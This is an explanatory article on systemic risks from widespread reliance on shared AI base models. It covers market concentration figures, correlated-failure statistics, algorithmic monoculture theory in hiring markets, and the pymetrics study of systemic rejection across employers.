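# AI risks that appear only after a model is widely adopted

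## Why wide use changes the risk

One company typically trains a general AI model, and then many others, such as banks, hospitals, software firms and recruiters, build products on it or use it to inform their decisions. As a result, an error, attack, outage or doubtful judgement that would otherwise affect one organisation affects all of them, often on the same day. Nobody can find these harms by examining only the model or one company's use of it, because they depend on who else relies on the model and for what. Researchers have documented some of these harms and so far only predicted others.

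### From one developer to many users

A developer is an organisation that trains and releases a base model, a general model that others build on. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or decisions, such as a bank that answers customers' questions with it or a recruiter that ranks CVs with it. Some companies are both, such as OpenAI, which trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT.

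Deployers get access to a base model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud company. The deployer sends text to it over the internet, through an API, and pays for the amount processed. If the developer changes a hosted model or switches it off, every deployer of that version is affected at once. The other way is to download the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine its behaviour, and run a copy on one's own machines. That copy keeps working when the developer's servers fail, but the developer cannot recall or repair it.

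Most deployers also adapt the model. They may write standing instructions for it, connect it to their databases, or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task). Adaptations can build on earlier ones. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, 7% of downloads are of models that have been adapted at least twice, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A deployer of such a model may not know which base model's faults it has inherited.

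### How concentrated the use is

No single figure covers all this use, and the available ones measure different things. Menlo Ventures, in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), estimated that Anthropic had 55% of business spending on hosted access, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, leaving 5% for everyone else. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's share deserves some caution. Spending also understates the use of cheaper models. Menlo estimated that open-source models had 4% of the spending but 19% of the usage.

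Payment records from Ramp, a corporate card and expenses company, show the same two developers leading. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of Ramp's American business customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026, while 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both. Some of these firms could presumably switch to one supplier when the other fails, though others may use the two for different jobs. Four lines of top models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of the spending. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two developers' revenue, and most of these are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. The data leave out free tools and AI features built into other software, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis cautioned in the FRED Blog's *Which businesses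 are using AI technology?* (2026). The second omission matters here because a firm can depend on a base model that it has never paid for directly.

The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of surveyed financial services firms ran internal workflows on outside base models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%.

Public use of chatbots seems to be concentrated in a few services, though estimates of ChatGPT's share vary widely. In the countries covered by OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, almost everyone who visited any chatbot website visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Hale's *ChatGPT market share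 falls below 50% for first time* (2026) put ChatGPT's share below half in June, but in September the firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). The two estimates probably count different things, since a real swing that large in three months is hard to believe.

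A different model family, Qwen, leads among downloadable models. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Qwen was the base of 69% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations on Hugging Face in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, while Meta's Llama was the base of 11%. Download counts are a rougher guide to use because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts once, while automated software tests may download the same small model repeatedly.

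Nearly all these shares are for a developer or a family of models rather than a single model. Two deployers that both pay Anthropic may run different models, with different instructions, on different tasks. So the figures give a rough idea of how far a shared problem could reach, but they don't show how often the deployers would fail together.

### Monoculture and correlated failure

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) described algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term to cover similar systems, including those that share a component such as training data or a base model. The wider definition suits base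 models better because two deployers seldom run identical products.

The main worry about a monoculture is correlated failure, in which failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

Suppose that 100 deployers each fail on 1% of days. On an average day one of them fails. That average is the same whether they all use one model or each uses its own, because averages add up regardless of any link between the parts. What changes is the spread around the average. For $n$ deployers that each fail with probability $p$, where $r$ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the daily number of failures is

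$$n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

Each deployer contributes $p(1-p)$ through its own ups and downs, and each link between two deployers adds more. With 100 deployers there are 4,950 pairs, so even a weak link counts for a lot. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average:

| Correlation $r$ | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
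|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 |

At $r=0$, a day with ten or more failures should occur about once in 36,000 years. At $r=1$, all 100 deployers fail together on one day in a hundred, or three or four times a year, and nobody fails on the other days. A value between 0 and 1 determines the spread of the daily number of failures, but not how often each number occurs. One simple way to get $r=0.5$ is for all the deployers to fail or succeed together on a random half of days and independently on the other half. All 100 then fail together on about one day in 200.

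In every row of the table, there are about 3,650 failures over ten years, and each deployer logs a failure on about 1% of days. The correlation becomes visible only when someone compares the dates across deployers' logs.

Whether simultaneous failures do more harm than scattered ones depends on what people can do when a deployer fails. If one clinic out of a hundred loses its booking assistant, patients can call another clinic, and engineers have only one system to repair. If all hundred lose it on the same morning, there is no other clinic to call. But simultaneous failures are better for a business that needs all 100 deployers to work at once. If each deployer fails on 1% of days, the business would have 99 good days in a hundred with perfectly correlated failures and about 37 with independent ones.

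"Independent" is also hard to define. The independence baseline is the expected rate of joint failures if each deployer kept its own failure rate but failed independently of the others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argued in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a claim of excess agreement is meaningful only relative to such a baseline, and that the analyst has to choose it. When they accounted for differences in difficulty between test questions, much of the apparent correlation between language models shrank, and some of it changed sign.

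The same thing can happen to the 100 deployers. Suppose one day in ten is hard for everyone, perhaps because of a rush of unusual requests. On hard days each deployer fails with probability 10%, independently of the others, and on easy days none fails. Each still fails on 1% of days overall, but $r$ is about 0.09 and the standard deviation is about 3.1, even though no two deployers share a model. An analyst who ignored the hard days would wrongly blame a monoculture for the correlation.

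### Five routes to harm

Reliance on one model can cause harm in five ways. Distinguishing them is useful because they show up in different data.

The simplest risk from wide use is a shared fault. A defect in the base model, a bad update or a breakdown in the computers that host it stops or corrupts many products at once. Such faults are accidental, and the timing of the failures usually makes the shared cause clear.

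When many products are built on the same model, an attacker who finds a jailbreak (an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse) can try it on all of them with almost no extra effort. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Past failure rates are a poor guide to this risk because the attacker chooses the time and the target.

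When many organisations repeat the same judgement, they can shut the same people out everywhere without any malfunction. If ten employers each reject half of the same applicants and decide independently, about one applicant in 1,024 is rejected by all ten. If all ten follow the same ranking, half are. Systemic rejection means being rejected by every employer one applied to. Outcome homogenization is the broader pattern in which the same people get the same result from many decision-makers more often than chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues measure it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence, which gives 512 in this example. Each employer would see only an ordinary 50% rejection rate in its own records.

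Harm can also arise when users of a model react to each other. If many investors take the same advice and sell the same asset, the price falls, which prompts more selling. Jo and colleagues mention that firms that separately adopt similar pricing algorithms can keep prices high without any agreement. The advice or the price may be sensible for any one user but cause harm when everyone acts on it. AI agents can similarly reinforce one another's mistakes, which is why Reid and colleagues warn that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. In hiring, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two competing firms can end up with worse recruits by sharing an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

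The last of the five is loss of variety. A thousand people may each get a good essay plan or business idea from the same model, but their results may still be more alike than what they would have produced on their own. No single result would be recorded as a failure. Variety also has practical uses, since a group whose members make different mistakes can catch more of them.

This differs from a rare fault that appears merely because a model is used more. A test of 1,000 uses will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a million uses, but a service with ten million uses a day will produce about ten cases daily. Those cases can be serious, and they too appear only after wide adoption, but they may be unrelated to each other. If a hundred unrelated models with the same fault rate replaced the one model, the ten daily cases would still occur, but the days on which everyone fails together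 would almost disappear. A larger test before release helps with a rare fault, but it can't by itself show how many organisations will later depend on the model.

### What sharing buys

Deployers have good reasons to share a model. They split the cost of training, which few of them could pay alone, and an improvement to the shared model reaches all of them, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. When a developer fixes a fault in a hosted model, every product that uses it can be safer the same day, including those of small deployers that would never have found the fault themselves. Fixes to downloaded weights spread more slowly because each deployer has to replace its own copy.

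A fair comparison has to allow for the shared model being more reliable. Suppose 100 deployers can either share one model that fails on 0.2% of days or use separate models that each fail independently on 1% of days. With the shared model, they suffer a fifth as many failures on average, but all 100 fail together on one day in 500. If ten simultaneous failures do ten times the harm of one, the shared model does a fifth as much harm as the separate models. If harm grows with the square of the number that fail together, so that ten simultaneous failures do a hundred times the harm of one, the shared model does about ten times as much harm.

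Bommasani and colleagues expected systems built on the same base model to produce more uniform outcomes, but in their experiments this did not always happen. Much depended on the method of adaptation. For both images and text, training only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged model gave more uniform outcomes than fine-tuning did. The experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than today's leading models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in those models. Still, the results are a reason to measure how correlated outcomes are in each case instead of inferring it from market share.

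## How a more accurate shared algorithm can lower the quality of hiring

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms can hire worse people by sharing a more accurate algorithm, even though the algorithm never malfunctions. Later work suggests that the loss is usually modest and that some applicants benefit.

### Two firms and one pool of candidates

In the model, each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. The firms see only noisy rankings. Each can use its own recruiters' ranking or a more accurate one from an algorithm available to both. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same errors. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its ranking, the second takes the highest remaining candidate on its own, and every candidate accepts.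 Welfare is the total true value of the two hires.

Suppose there are three candidates. Ann is worth 10, Ben and Cal are worth practically nothing, and the true order is Ann, Ben, Cal. One standard way to describe ranking errors is the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by an accuracy number $\phi$. At $\phi=1$ the ranking is pure guesswork. Let $\phi$ be 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. The chances of each place for Ann are then:

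| | Ann first | Ann second | Ann third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own ranking | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| The shared algorithm | 60.2% | 27.4% | 12.4% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list, so they miss Ann only when she is third. Welfare is $10 \times 0.876 = 8.76$.

If both firms use their own rankings, the first firm misses Ann 42.9% of the time, and the second, using a separate ranking, picks her in 73.0% of those cases. Both miss her 11.6% of the time, and welfare is 8.84. If both use the algorithm, the first firm misses Ann less often (39.8%), but the second picks her in only 68.8% of those cases because it uses the same list that ranked someone else above her.

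The firms will nevertheless both adopt the algorithm. The next table gives the expected value of one firm's hire, before anyone knows which firm goes first:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 4.42 | 4.31 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 4.63 | 4.38 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and each gets a hire of quality 4.38 instead of the 4.42 it would get if both used recruiters. The total is highest, at 8.94, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiters. If the second firm then switches to the algorithm, its own hire improves by 0.06 and its rival's worsens by 0.25, but it has no reason to consider its rival's loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

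The loss from both firms adopting the algorithm is only about 1% in this example, and it depends on the algorithm being slightly better than the recruiters. If the algorithm's accuracy were below about 2.13, one of the firms would keep its own ranking. If it were above about 2.31, two firms sharing the algorithm would hire better people than two firms using their recruiters.

### The theorem and its conditions

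The general result applies to any noisy ranking method whose accuracy can rise smoothly towards perfection, as long as greater accuracy improves the first choice on average. Two further conditions must hold.

One is a "preference for the first position". Draw two independent rankings, $\pi$ and $\sigma$, of equal accuracy, and look only at the cases where they disagree about the top candidate. The candidate at the top of $\pi$ must still be better on average than the runner-up in $\pi$:

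$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1-\pi_2 \mid \pi_1\neq\sigma_1]>0$$

This means a firm hiring second must do better with an independent ranking than with its rival's when the two are equally accurate. The other condition, a "preference for weaker competition," is that a firm hiring second with its own ranking does better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever its rival does, even though welfare would be higher if neither firm adopted it.

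The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own recruiter's ranking, because an independent ranking has value. The firm would adopt a nearly perfect algorithm, so at some accuracy in between it is indifferent. At that point, welfare when both firms adopt equals the value of a recruiter's pick when hiring first plus the value of a recruiter's pick when hiring second, after the algorithm. When neither firm adopts, the first pick has the same value, but the second is better because it follows a less accurate rival, so total welfare is higher. A tiny further improvement in the algorithm makes both firms strictly prefer it, even though welfare would still be higher if neither used it.

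Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of error in the rankings. The Mallows model always satisfies them. Another common model adds random noise to each candidate's true value and ranks the candidates by the result. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, with three candidates, the conditions hold for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and for Laplace noise, which has fatter tails.

The effect depends on the kind of noise in the rankings, which few employers will know. It disappears with Gumbel noise, because a ranking with this noise is equivalent to drawing names one at a time, with better candidates more likely at each draw. After a rival has hired the top name on a list, the next name is as good, on average, as the top remaining name on a separate list of equal accuracy. Firms therefore gain nothing from independent rankings and do best with the most accurate ranking available. With Laplace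 noise and 15 candidates, a firm can do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan computed are small. In one case with Gaussian noise, the loss was about 4%. With three firms and four candidates under the Mallows model, the expected value of each firm's hire was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the Mallows model ignores how far apart the candidates are. In the example above, recruiters under the model would confuse Ann with Ben just as often if Ben were worth 9.9, which real recruiters are unlikely to do.

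### How bad it can get

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the two-firm model, from a paper Jon Kleinberg co-wrote, to any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings. At an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own ranking. The price of anarchy is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. In the example with Ann, it is 8.94/8.76, or about 1.02. The paper proves that it is never more than 2, so at any equilibrium, firms that choose for themselves get at least half of the best achievable welfare.

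The total value of the firms' hires in equilibrium is at least half of the total in the best arrangement. When a firm's turn comes in equilibrium, other firms may already have hired the person it would have hired in the best arrangement. If the people taken in this way account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is also at least half of the best total, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Suppose each firm, acting alone, switched to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. The expected values of the firms' hires after these separate switches would add up to more than half of the best total. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium total must be at least as large as that sum.

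The bound requires that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had noted that if some workers cost more than they produce, the best total can be positive while the equilibrium total is negative, so the ratio of the two means little. The rankings must also be "stochastically consistent": if every other candidate's place is fixed, the better of the two remaining candidates must be at least as likely to get the higher remaining place as the lower one. Mallows rankings meet this condition, as do rankings with independent Gaussian or Laplace noise. If the rankings are not stochastically consistent, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

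For milder bias, suppose the correct order of two candidates is at least $1-\delta$ times as likely as the wrong order. The bound becomes

$$1+\frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

If the correct order can be half as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee falls from half of the best value to a fifth of it.

The bound of 2 is a loose guarantee, since a market that lost 40% of the value of its hires would still satisfy it, though Kleinberg and colleagues consider it reassuring. But the case they use to show that the loss can approach half is a weak argument against monoculture, because the best arrangement in that case is also a monoculture. Of the two shared algorithms in the example, one always finds the single best candidate and orders everyone else at random, and the other reliably puts the two good candidates near the top. The loss arises because every firm uses the first algorithm, when it would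 be best for all of them to use the second.

### What changes with many firms

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms, a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. Every firm wants the applicants with the highest true value, but applicants differ in which firm they like best. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus noise, which is the same at every firm if they share an algorithm and drawn separately for each firm if their algorithms vary. All firms end up with the same cutoff score, and applicants take their favourite among the firms where they clear it.

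When each firm uses a different algorithm, an applicant gets a job if their highest score clears the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the largest error in each applicant's favor becomes about the same for everyone, provided that very large errors are rare enough. True value then decides who gets a job, and in the limit firms hire only the best applicants. This holds even if each firm's own evaluation is much noisier than the shared algorithm. When firms share an algorithm, adding more firms doesn't help, because each applicant still gets only one score.

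Here too, the case for variety depends on the shape of the errors. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the result reverses when the noise has a long tail, meaning that huge overestimates are not so rare. Jobs then go to whoever received a huge overestimate somewhere, and in the limit the varied market hires at random.

Who gains is also less obvious than one might expect:

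- Firms hire better people with varied algorithms, if the noise is well behaved.
- Applicants who get a job do better with a shared algorithm. A score that clears the cutoff at one firm clears it everywhere, so they all get their first choice.
- Some strong applicants do worse with a shared algorithm. They would almost certainly find a job somewhere in a varied market, but one bad score can now leave them with nothing. The weaker applicants whom the algorithm overrates take those jobs.
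- Applicants who can apply widely do better with varied algorithms, because each application is another draw. With a shared algorithm, extra applications don't raise the chance of getting a job.

The advantage of applying widely tends to go to people who are already well off. Peng and Garg cite data from the Common App, an American college application system, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

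Firms in this model cannot choose their algorithm. This explains much of the contrast with the two-firm results, where a firm can use an independent ranking if it would gain enough from doing so.

### Does a shared algorithm shut more people out?

Many critics of monoculture care more about the rejected applicants than about the quality of hires. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argued that a single employer with an arbitrary hiring rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, does not usually wrong those it turns away, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. Discrimination and broken promises are wrong for other reasons. But if many employers apply the same rule, the same person can lose access to a large part of the job market, which Creel and Hellman call systemic exclusion. They hold that harm on this scale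 needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide and even a rule that serves the employers well may not.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this objection fails, along with most others. Raghavan is also a co-author of the two-firm theorem. Their main point is that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs, 500 of them won't get one, whichever algorithms the employers use. A candidate rejected by one firm also won't necessarily be rejected by all, because once that firm hires its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.

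The earlier example of ten employers who each reject half of their applicants can therefore describe CV screening, but not the final allocation of jobs. In screening, an employer can let through as many people as it likes, as with the four million applications screened by the vendor pymetrics. In the final allocation, the employers would have to fill almost twice as many jobs if they decided independently as they would if they shared an algorithm.

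Creel thinks screening matters in itself because people whose applications never reach a human reader had no chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began. They accept that an interview can be useful practice, but think getting through the screening is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

They also doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group. People can miss out in a varied market without any algorithm ranking them last. If every firm ranks someone second, and each has a different favourite, that person gets no job. The risk in a market with 90 algorithms is therefore not just the chance that all 90 share the same bias. When rankings are random, the risk is the same in both systems. Monoculture is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group or other,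 and variety is riskier if none is.

The fixed number of jobs seems a good answer to the claim that monoculture leaves more people out of work, but the same reasoning is less convincing for loans. Hedden and Raghavan treat the supply of credit as roughly fixed too, but a bank that lends to anyone above a certain score may simply lend less when more people fall below it. They accept that varied algorithms would exclude fewer people if lenders kept their thresholds fixed.

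In Peng and Garg's model, with well-behaved noise, a shared algorithm leaves more strong applicants without jobs than varied algorithms do. A better evaluation would have got these applicants hired, so their exclusion is the hardest to justify in Creel and Hellman's terms. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can be an ensemble, which combines the scores of all the varied algorithms. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble hired the best people, varied algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They concede that ensembles may be impractical. Combining the judgements of every firm's hiring managers would mean asking all of them about every candidate, which is much of the work the algorithm was supposed to save.

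### Candidates who never get a chance to prove themselves

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling is about exploration, or trying candidates about whom little is known. A hiring platform that always shows recruiters the candidates it currently ranks highest may never collect the evidence that it underrated someone else. Separate algorithms make different mistakes. If each of five had an independent 20% chance of underrating a good candidate, the chance that all five would do so is 1 in 3,125.

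In Hedden and Raghavan's formal version, people arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates, picking whichever has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may stop trying it and never learn that it is better. Over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up mistaken about which option is better if everyone sees a single shared record than if several separate groups each see only their own.

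In hiring, firms cannot all hire the same favourite, so some must try lower-ranked people. Hedden and Raghavan therefore also simulated firms hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Firms using varied algorithms still made better hires than firms sharing an ordinary one, and an observer with all the data could better identify the best candidates at the end. But each firm in the varied market began with its own sample of evidence on every candidate, so together the firms started with more information. An ensemble with the same starting evidence made better hires than the varied algorithms and identified the best candidates about as well. Much of the advantage in this simulation may therefore come from the extra evidence rather than from exploration. Large platforms also experiment deliberately, and recruiters who ignore the recommendations add some exploration.

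Even so, exploration weakens one of Hedden and Raghavan's replies about exclusion. Creel (2025), in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, warned that the same person might be wrongly rejected again and again. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm updates its rankings on things like recent job performance and new credentials. But someone who never gets hired can earn new credentials but has no recent job performance to show, and that is the evidence that would most directly correct the mistake. An algorithm that doesn't explore could keep making the same error about the same person for years, even though a fixed number of jobs keeps the total number of jobless people the same. This is probably the strongest form of Creel and Hellman's worry.

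Creel and Hellman's remedy is to pick at random, for each decision, among classifiers that are about equally accurate. If one classifier misses Alice and another misses Juan, both then have a chance at some firms, with little or no loss to the employers. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues more broadly that fairness often requires randomness when machine learning allocates scarce goods. Hedden and Raghavan object that candidates have unequal claims to a job, and that fairness may require giving it to the person with the strongest claim. This objection is reasonable against a general lottery, but it is weaker when two equally good classifiers disagree, since the employer then has little basis for saying whose claim is stronger.

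Choosing randomly among classifiers cannot help if they all learned from data with the same gap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Retraining on the same data helps when an error came from chance in the training process, but not when the data include nobody like the applicant. Every model may then reject that applicant, even if they are qualified. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records.

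## Four million job applications screened by one vendor

A vendor that screens applicants for many employers can see whether those employers are rejecting the same people, which no employer can tell from its own records. One such vendor, pymetrics, gave its data to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), who analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022 in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. People who applied to several positions were rejected from all of them more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. It is less clear that sharing a vendor caused this, and nobody knows how many of the rejections were mistakes.

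### Earlier tests

Researchers first looked for outcome homogenization in public datasets. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of models either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. With loan and census data, models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on separate records, though not in every test. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

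The results for shared base models were mixed. In the image tasks, models trained without a base model surprisingly had the most uniform failures. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models picked up the quirks of the one set of celebrity photographs they learned from, while the base model had also learned from a much larger collection.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, three for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions from faces, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one dataset of spoken commands, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%.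 With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9%.

Improvements mostly helped people whom the other systems already served well. When one system improved, on average only 10% of the errors it fixed were on items that the other two systems also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. On one dataset, Amazon's system corrected 78 of these items between 2020 and 2021 but made new errors on 78 others, which all three systems then got wrong.

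People can also fail on the same cases. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results were even more uniform than the models'. But the models' results were most uniform for the darkest skin, while the uniformity of the dermatologists' results did not vary significantly with skin tone.

All these experiments used standard test data. Toups explained in *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, that the team did not know where the commercial systems were used or whom they affected. The pymetrics data cover real applicants and employers.

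### From games to recommendations

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random profiles in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays like the current staff, which may or may not mean that they would do the job well.

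On average, 41.8% of a position's applicants get no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues count this as a rejection because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, far too many for people to read. That seems a reasonable approximation, but employers make the final decision and use the scores in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on smaller pools of applicants, which found that recruiters short-listed between 18% and 31% of people ranked in the bottom half.

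Twelve of pymetrics's games are the same for every position, and the company stores each applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days. Someone who plays badly because they are tired that day may be judged on those results in every application pymetrics screens for most of a year.

The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. If one of these models rejects an applicant at one company, it will reject the same game results at another. But very few people applied to two employers with the same model, so most of the overlap in rejections must have come from different models that responded similarly to the same game results.

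### How many people does everyone reject?

Among people who submitted a given number of applications, the observed rate of systemic rejection is the share who received no recommendations. The independence baseline treats each application as an independent trial with its own chance of success, so the number of recommendations follows a Poisson-binomial distribution.

Suppose that 100 people all apply to three positions, which recommend 70%, 60% and 50% of applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance of three rejections is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. The full distribution is:

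| Recommendations | Expected number of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 21 |

If 15 of the 100 get no recommendation, the observed rate is 15%, or 2.5 times the baseline. It could reach 30% at most, because the most lenient position rejects only 30 people. In the pymetrics data, applicants applied to different positions, so the researchers calculated a baseline for each person and took the average.

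The observed rate exceeded the baseline regardless of how many positions people applied to. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. For a rough comparison, if every position rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and about one in 6,000 from all ten. The 4% figure has attracted more attention, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, while the 10% figure represents about 3,600 people.

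Differences in applicants' suitability could have produced this excess without a shared vendor. Suppose that every employer decides independently, and that 17% of applicants have an 86% chance of rejection at each position while the rest have a 33% chance. The average rejection rate is still about 42%. About 10% of people who apply to four positions would then be rejected from all of them, as would about 4% of those who apply to ten, which matches both of the reported figures.

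The example shows only that the reported figures allow this, not that it happened. Jo and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence. Toups and colleagues kept their baseline simple because a case that is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another, so correcting for difficulty can hide a blind spot that all the judges share. People who consistently score low on the pymetrics games may be poor candidates, or the games may measure their ability inaccurately. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs or how well the scores predict performance.

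### The comparison with 83,000 fictitious applications

To check whether independence is a realistic baseline for hiring, Bommasani and colleagues applied the same method to an earlier experiment. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies and recorded which ones led an employer to make contact within 30 days. Here the baseline predicted systemic rejection well:

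| Applications per fictitious person | Number of people | Baseline | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

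This is weaker evidence than it looks, because employers had little reason to favor or reject the same fictitious applicants. Kline and colleagues wanted to measure discrimination, so they made the applications about equally appealing and assigned details such as work history at random. Bommasani and colleagues treated two applications as coming from the same person if they matched on name, race, sex, age group and a few other traits, so the "same person" could have a different work history at each company.

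Race could have led employers to make similar decisions, but its effect was too small to noticeably change the share of people rejected everywhere. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. If employers otherwise decided independently, 6.4% of people would fail at all ten of their applications, the same to one decimal place as with no racial gap.

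The experiment also bypassed the kind of screening that pymetrics sells, because Kline and colleagues filled in passing answers whenever an employer required a personality test. The companies' decisions might therefore have looked independent in these data even if many of the companies had shared a testing vendor.

The two datasets differ in other ways too. Kline and colleagues recorded whether employers contacted applicants, which happened for about a quarter of applications, whereas pymetrics recommended more than half of its applicants. The jobs in Kline's study were all entry-level and American, while the pymetrics positions went up to director and were located around the world. A better comparison would follow the same real people as they applied to employers with unrelated vendors, but Bommasani and colleagues know of no practical way to get other vendors' data.

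### Applying more widely

Perhaps some people failed everywhere because they applied only for jobs that did not suit them. With human recruiters, it would be very hard to find out how they would have done elsewhere. A pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results, so the company could run more of its models on the applicants. Bommasani and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 people and obtained usable results for 939 of them on 495 models.

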